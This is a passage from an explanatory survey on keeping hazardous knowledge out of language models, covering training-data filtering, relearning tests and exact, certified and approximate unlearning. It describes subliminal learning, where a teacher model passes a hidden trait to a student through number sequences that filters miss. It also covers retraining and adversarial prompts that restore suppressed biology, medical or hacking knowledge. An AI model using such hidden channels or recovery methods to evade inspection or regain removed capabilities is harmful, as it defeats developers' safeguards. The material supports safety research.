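Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. When the models had to score each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored almost exactly at chance. When they could compare the answers, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may be test-taking skill. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. The first row of the table excludes those 405, but subtler tricks may still work on the rest. The scores alone can't distinguish such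 tricks from knowledge of biology that the filter failed to remove.

Extra training on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions raised the biology scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about 2 points each, so the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format.

The researchers also tried adding documents full of false biology to the training text. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

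### What the filter misses

On the researchers' test documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The main training text contained about 410 million documents. If one in 1,000 was relevant, a filter that caught 98% of them would have missed more than 7,000. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats the difficulty of labelling text accurately as a critical weakness of filtering.

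A model may need only a few short passages to learn something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from short quotations in them. Removing every document with a French phrase would also have removed a lot of English, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models ignorant of medicine but not of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' ability in biology than filtering documents.

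They wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and their classifier used medical content as a proxy for it. As they point out, some text makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical knowledge.

### Documents that arrive later

Filtering controls what a model learns in training but not what someone later puts in its prompt. The prompt is another source of side information, and as with the two-vote release, two sources that are harmless separately can reveal a hidden fact when combined.

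O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 specialist papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, made models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood both further training on the topic and an abstract in the prompt.

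The question writer had instructions to make the answers trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can look things up, but not that they can do work that requires the missing background. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can find the right document may gain little from having a model read it. They think companies that keep their models' weights private might benefit from training a filtered model and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

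### Skills that no document contains

A filter can look for documents that state a fact, but there may be no documents specific to a skill. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, found that its models became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Moonshot removed both from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, but kept the general coding tasks.

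It also trained a version without these removals, for comparison. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

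| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest must have come from general training or from security material that Moonshot missed, and the comparison can't show how much came from each. Finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding the program, which ordinary coding tasks also teach. K3.1 Pro was also built on the same base model as K3, so the removals couldn't take away anything the base model had already learned.

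*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot was not trying to hide the skill completely.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar limit for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Unlike precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. They tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Retraining this model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

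### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

A filter can miss information that a model still learns from the filtered data. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the results. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the training data never mentioned them.

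If the student's behaviour depends on what the researchers told the teacher, then by the data-processing inequality the numbers must carry information about what the teacher was told. This is true even if every filter and human inspector finds nothing in them.

The effect has appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another small open model, Gemma 3 4B. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

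A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ, which gives the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by η·JᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the inner product with δ:

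η · δᵀJᵀJδ = η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

Imitating the teacher on any prompts, including number sequences, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the product can be negative. (The calculation assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a little extra training. A teacher that is merely following an instruction has unchanged weights, so the argument applies to it only loosely.)

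The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, a student trained in another way might not acquire the trait. The numbers would still contain the information, because the training method only affects which readers can extract it.

### Is the information missing, or just harder to get?

A low test score doesn't show how close a model is to being able to produce the answers, so researchers also measure how much work it takes to make up for the filtering.

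Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model still learned something about medical writing from the filtered text, but very slowly. A linear reader could also identify medical tokens from the filtered models' internal vectors almost as accurately as from an unfiltered model's. The filtered models could therefore learn to refuse medical questions that they couldn't answer.

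In one of two tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia text not specifically related to dangerous biology. Any knowledge of dangerous biology that reappeared would almost certainly have come from inside the model. None did, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This is the study's best evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just suppressed, although a different method might still have brought something out.

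The other text was the specialist literature, including papers behind the test questions. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could withstand. Since those papers contain the missing information, this test measures only how much training is needed to learn it. The researchers concede that this amount is modest, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect collecting good data to be harder. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000.

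Even learning speed can be a misleading measure. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the models in much shorter runs. Models with different weights can compute exactly the same function, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12, but learn at different speeds. By switching to equivalent weights, they could make the filtered model learn about as fast as the unfiltered one, or make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. So the original difference in speed didn't have to come from missing information.

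They use a toy model to show that the two have little to do with each other. The model is a single number θ that starts at 0, and the secret Y is either +1 or −1. Suppose that training on the secret moves θ a tenth of the way to Y, and training on a harmless example moves it a tenth of the way back to 0. Someone later retrains the model on the secret until θ is within 0.1 of Y.

| Original training | θ at release | Information about Y | Steps to relearn |
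|---|---|---|---|
| The secret comes last | 0.1 × Y | 1 bit | 21 |
| 50 harmless examples follow the secret | About 0.0005 × Y | 1 bit | 22 |
| The developer removes the secret | 0 | 0 bits | 22 |

In the second case, θ is so close to zero that the model behaves almost as if it had never seen the secret, yet the sign of θ still reveals it. Removing the secret eliminates this leak but doesn't make relearning any slower.

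Relearning can also be almost instant when a model contains no information about the task. Suppose the input is +1 or −1, the correct answer equals the input, and the model's answer is a times the input, with a = 0 at release. The model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer, but one training step of the right size sets a to 1. Rosati and colleagues conclude that no measurement of mutual information at release can by itself guarantee slow relearning. Complete filtering can make the weights independent of the excluded documents, but the permitted text may still have taught the model nearly everything else it needs to learn their contents.

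A developer may be able to slow relearning more by using the unwanted text in training than by leaving it out. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. Models trained this way needed substantially more medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model than models trained on data with medical documents or tokens removed. The suppression also reduced medical ability beyond the documents it was applied to. But a model that has processed those documents may still contain information about them that a filtered model could not have.

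## Can knowledge already in a model be removed for good?

A developer who finds out too late that a model has learned something unwanted can try to change its weights, which researchers call machine unlearning. The weights are now the release, and the readers are everyone who later uses the model, inspects it or trains it further. The developer may have any of three goals:

- The model no longer states the fact.
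- The weights carry no information about the fact.
- The weights look like those of a model that never trained on certain records.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain the removal of information with a model whose weights store the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Let Y be the answer to "1948 or 1949?", θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if I(U(θ);Y) = 0, which means that U(θ) would have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training, if the true answer had been 1949. By the data-processing inequality, nobody could then work out the answer from U(θ) alone.

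Making a model stop stating a fact is a much weaker goal than removing the fact. Suppose the right year is 1948, and the developer trains the model to avoid it until the model gives 1948 a probability of 1% and 1949 a probability of 99%. The model nearly always answers wrongly, but anyone who knows what the developer did can recover the fact by picking the less likely year.

Making a model resemble one that never saw the records is a separate goal from removing information about Y. Setting every weight to zero removes all of that information, but the result is nothing like a model retrained without the records. A retrained model may still contain information about the year from other documents.

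### Exact unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning for a specified set of records, the forget set. The updated weights must have the same probability distribution as the weights of a model trained from scratch on the remaining records. (Training involves random choices, so the definition compares distributions and not single models.)

Retraining from scratch without the data removes the knowledge by definition, but it takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce the computation is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions, so that a deletion affects only some of them. Another is to log the training in enough detail to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates while training existing models further. To delete some records,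 the system returns to a copy of the model saved before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the training without them. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a random 5% of the records, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit.

This works only if the developer kept the log from the start, and it saves little training when the deleted records are scattered. If k records appear at random points in a single pass through the data, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. The developer can therefore skip about half the training when deleting one record, but less than 0.3% when deleting 400.

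### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning accepts an approximation to retraining, with a proven limit on the difference. In the definition used by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if

P(unlearned weights ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained weights ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible weights, and if the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The inequality has the same form as the one for differential privacy. Retraining achieves it with ε = δ = 0. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, someone who initially thinks that a model is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained can't become more than 73% sure which it is.

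Koloskova and colleagues first shrink the weights, if necessary, until their overall size is below a fixed limit. They then train on the retained records, limiting the size of each step and adding random noise. Because of the limit on the weights, a run that starts from the original model and a run that starts from a model that never saw the deleted records begin within a known distance of each other. The noise then makes their results increasingly hard to tell apart. The certificate therefore compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without those records and then put through the same noisy steps.

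Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers, deleting a random 10% of the data. A network with 20,000 parameters regained 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, while retraining took 30. On a harder task, which used a small trainable network on top of a larger one pretrained on public images, the advantage shrank to 32 passes against 34. They warn that the method may be hard to scale to models with very many parameters.

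*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to preserve accuracy by adding the noise to one block of weights at a time. It also points out that a certificate covering any starting weights cannot also guarantee good accuracy in fewer steps than retraining needs. If it could, a developer could start from random weights and train a good model in fewer steps than that, which is a contradiction because training from random weights is retraining.

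### Why convex models are easier

Certificates are easier to prove if the training loss has a single minimum. Suppose the loss on the retained records is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least μ > 0 everywhere. The distance from any weights to the retrained weights is then at most the size of the gradient at those weights divided by μ. For example, if the loss is (θ − 3)², then μ is 2. At θ = 3.1 the gradient is 0.2, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the distance to the minimum. The developer can calculate this bound without retraining. In a neural network, the gradient can be close to zero at many different settings of the weights, so a small gradient doesn't show how far away a retrained model would be.

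A model can be very close to a retrained one and still reveal the knowledge a method tried to remove. In the toy model of Rosati and colleagues, even a tiny difference from the retrained weight revealed the secret. To certify that readers can't tell the edited model from the retrained one, a method has to add enough noise to mask the remaining difference.

Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that after many deletions, the totals a program stores can drift from the true totals for the remaining records. The weights may then solve the stored equations perfectly but be too far from the retrained weights. Their method bounds this drift and checks the actual weights before release. They tested it on ridge regression, a simple linear method, applied to the frozen internal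 vectors of a 3-billion-parameter model. The certificate covers only the regression, so anything the frozen layers had learned from the deleted records would remain.

Other recent extensions have similar restrictions. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) covers models that many parties train together without pooling their data, but only with convex losses. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that keep learning new tasks, and finds that certified deletion then conflicts with retaining the old ones. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different criterion and proves, for small neural networks, that the weights after unlearning nearly satisfy the conditions for an optimum on the retained records. None of these papers certifies that records have been deleted from all the layers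 of a large language model.

### What a certificate doesn't hide

Suppose a password occurs only in the deleted records, and the retained records would be the same whatever the password was. A model retrained on the retained records contains no information about the password. If δ is zero, then for every possible password, the probability that unlearning produces any particular weights is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining produces them. Seeing the weights can therefore change the odds between two passwords by at most a factor of e^(2ε), which is about 7.4 when ε is 1.

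If other records imply the fact, the certificate doesn't guarantee its removal, because a model retrained without the deleted records may reveal it too. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a model retrained without one patient's records may infer that patient's illness from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt.

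### Approximate methods and the order of training

Most unlearning methods for language models come with no certificate. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does something similar but is less likely to destabilise the model. RMU disrupts the model's internal vectors on chosen topics.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient ascent using only the deleted records can't in general match retraining without them, because its result depends on the order in which the model was originally trained on its data. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss on a deleted record is (θ − y)². Each step of gradient ascent moves θ away from y, say by 10% of the distance between them. Two models trained on the same data in different orders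 might start at 1.0 and 1.1. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1, so after 50 steps it has grown from 0.1 to almost 12, and the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem concerns linear regression, but Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using three unlearning methods. The models usually forgot most slowly when the unwanted data had come last in training, and the change in their maths accuracy varied by over 20 percentage points depending on the training order. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that also use the retained records. Failing to match a retrained model also doesn't prove that the weights still contain the fact.

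### How much knowledge comes back?

TOFU, a common benchmark, trains a model on facts about fictitious authors and then tests methods for making it forget some of those authors. Its main score measures how closely the model's probabilities for right and wrong answers match those of a model never trained on those authors. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But adversarial prompts recovered the targeted information 72.8% to 84.3% of the time after unlearning, compared with 87.5% before. A model can therefore do well on this one measure while still containing most of what it was supposed to forget.

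Deeb and Roger looked for remaining knowledge by training the model further instead of prompting it. They chose facts that don't help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on some and tested it on the others. The retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so any improvement beyond guessing had to come from information still in the weights.

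The researchers tried three unlearning methods, including RMU and a version of gradient ascent, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then retrained the unlearned models and the original model in the same way. On facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Guessing scores 25%, so the share of knowledge recovered was somewhat lower. Much of the accuracy returned even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

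Invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model were easier to remove. The recovery rate was below 35% after two of the three methods. Tests such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on ordinary knowledge.

Knowledge can also return by accident. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites a finding that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. This might happen because rounding can erase the small weight changes made by unlearning. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.62 to 0.58 and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.2, both values become 0.6.

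Some newer methods better resist further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that earlier methods mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal vectors, which further training easily restores. Its own method alters weaker patterns, and much less knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity returns. *SHRED* (Hu and Rostami, 2026) also reports resistance to further training. *BLADE* (2026) achieves almost complete forgetting on the TOFU benchmark, but some of the knowledge returns after one more pass of training on the forgotten data.

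Such results should be compared with a model retrained without the deleted text, since even that model can learn the text if someone trains it on it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison. Models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO recovered the text quickly, while the paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining. Even matching the retrained model's learning speed wouldn't prove removal, for the reasons Rosati and colleagues gave.

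### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning often harms knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P., 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark. Only one passed the paper's test for retained knowledge, and outsiders could tell from the resulting model's answers which data the developer had removed.

Tiwary and colleagues propose having the original model draft each answer and rejecting the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. This improved knowledge retention for nine of the eleven methods and made it harder to tell from the answers what had been removed. But the provider has to keep running a model that still contains the data, so this protects only against readers who can't access the weights.

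### Removing data or suppressing outputs?

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are different aims, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data may want it removed, even if the model can still infer things about them. Suppression is closer to what the European Court of Justice required of Google in a 2019 ruling, which was to hide certain search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues think that people often really want suppression. Since suppression is never perfect, they suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort.

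Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for the deletion of specified records, judged by comparison with a model retrained without them. By this standard, a lower score on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge counts as suppression rather than unlearning, because the benchmark includes no retrained model for comparison.

Deletion in this sense can require a developer to give up more than suppression does. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on worked maths solutions that its developer had no right to use. Blocking the questions those solutions answer would leave the model with any general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, deleting their influence means removing the skill too.

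The survey *SoK* (2025) considers suppression the more practical aim because permanent erasure is hard to guarantee. Deeb and Roger agree that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. But they prefer to aim for removal because researchers tend to overestimate how well suppression will resist attacks. The difference matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can retrain those.

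### Facts that other facts imply

A fact may survive removal because the model can deduce it from other facts. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model loses the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. To rule this out, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter goal, "deep unlearning", which requires that the removed fact no longer follow, under a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains.

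*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts about Harry Potter characters. Removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from a model may leave in place the fact that they have the same parents, which implies it. The researchers searched for chains of facts that implied each target fact. They then tried removing only the targets, removing every supporting fact as well, or removing just enough supporting facts to break every chain they had found. The results with NPO were as follows.

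| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Answers about nearby facts unchanged (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100 | 90.0 |
| | Targets only | 0.79 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 64.7 | 87.8 |
| | Targets and enough to break the chains | 0.93 | 77.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 100 | 81.4 |
| | Targets only | 0.57 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
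| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| | Targets and enough to break the chains | 0.70 | 90.0 | 71.2 |

The forgetting score is 1 if the model gets at least one fact wrong in every chain. A broken model can therefore score perfectly, which probably explains the third Gemma row. Breaking the chains selectively did less damage, but the search didn't find every chain. The method also became less effective with more targets. For Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

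### When is removal possible?

Some of these failures may be due to the methods, but one limit applies to every method. Let B be the answers the model must still be able to give. Anyone with the weights can compute B, so by the data-processing inequality the weights reveal at least as much about a fact A as B does. If B determines A, so do the weights, however the developer rewrites them. Obfuscating the weights can't hide A either if readers can efficiently extract it from every working copy.

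If the abilities we want to keep carry no information about the fact, none of these theorems rules out removing it. Retraining can then remove it, as with the password above, but whether a method that needs less compute can do the same is an open question. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) argues that facts and reasoning may be separable inside a model. When a small training step makes a model forget a fact, the effect on its reasoning is roughly proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for recalling facts and one for reasoning. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, reasoning hardly changes. But this approximation holds only for small steps, and it doesn't prove that the fact has left the weights.

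Bogen and colleagues accept that developers may be able to remove some specific dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But they point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and that removing all of it from a model would go too far. They therefore dispute a claim in the 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, led by Yoshua Bengio, that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for making weapons.

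The filtering experiments in the previous section suggest that the answer depends on the subject, since filtering worked much better against specialised biology than against hacking skills.

Removal may also be useful when it can't be complete. A formula may follow from chemistry but still be hard to find, so if a model no longer states it, the user has to derive it. How much this delays someone depends on what they already know and how well the model reasons. Bogen and colleagues note that a single harmless detail may be all an expert lacks. A model that can derive the formula itself saves its user the work.
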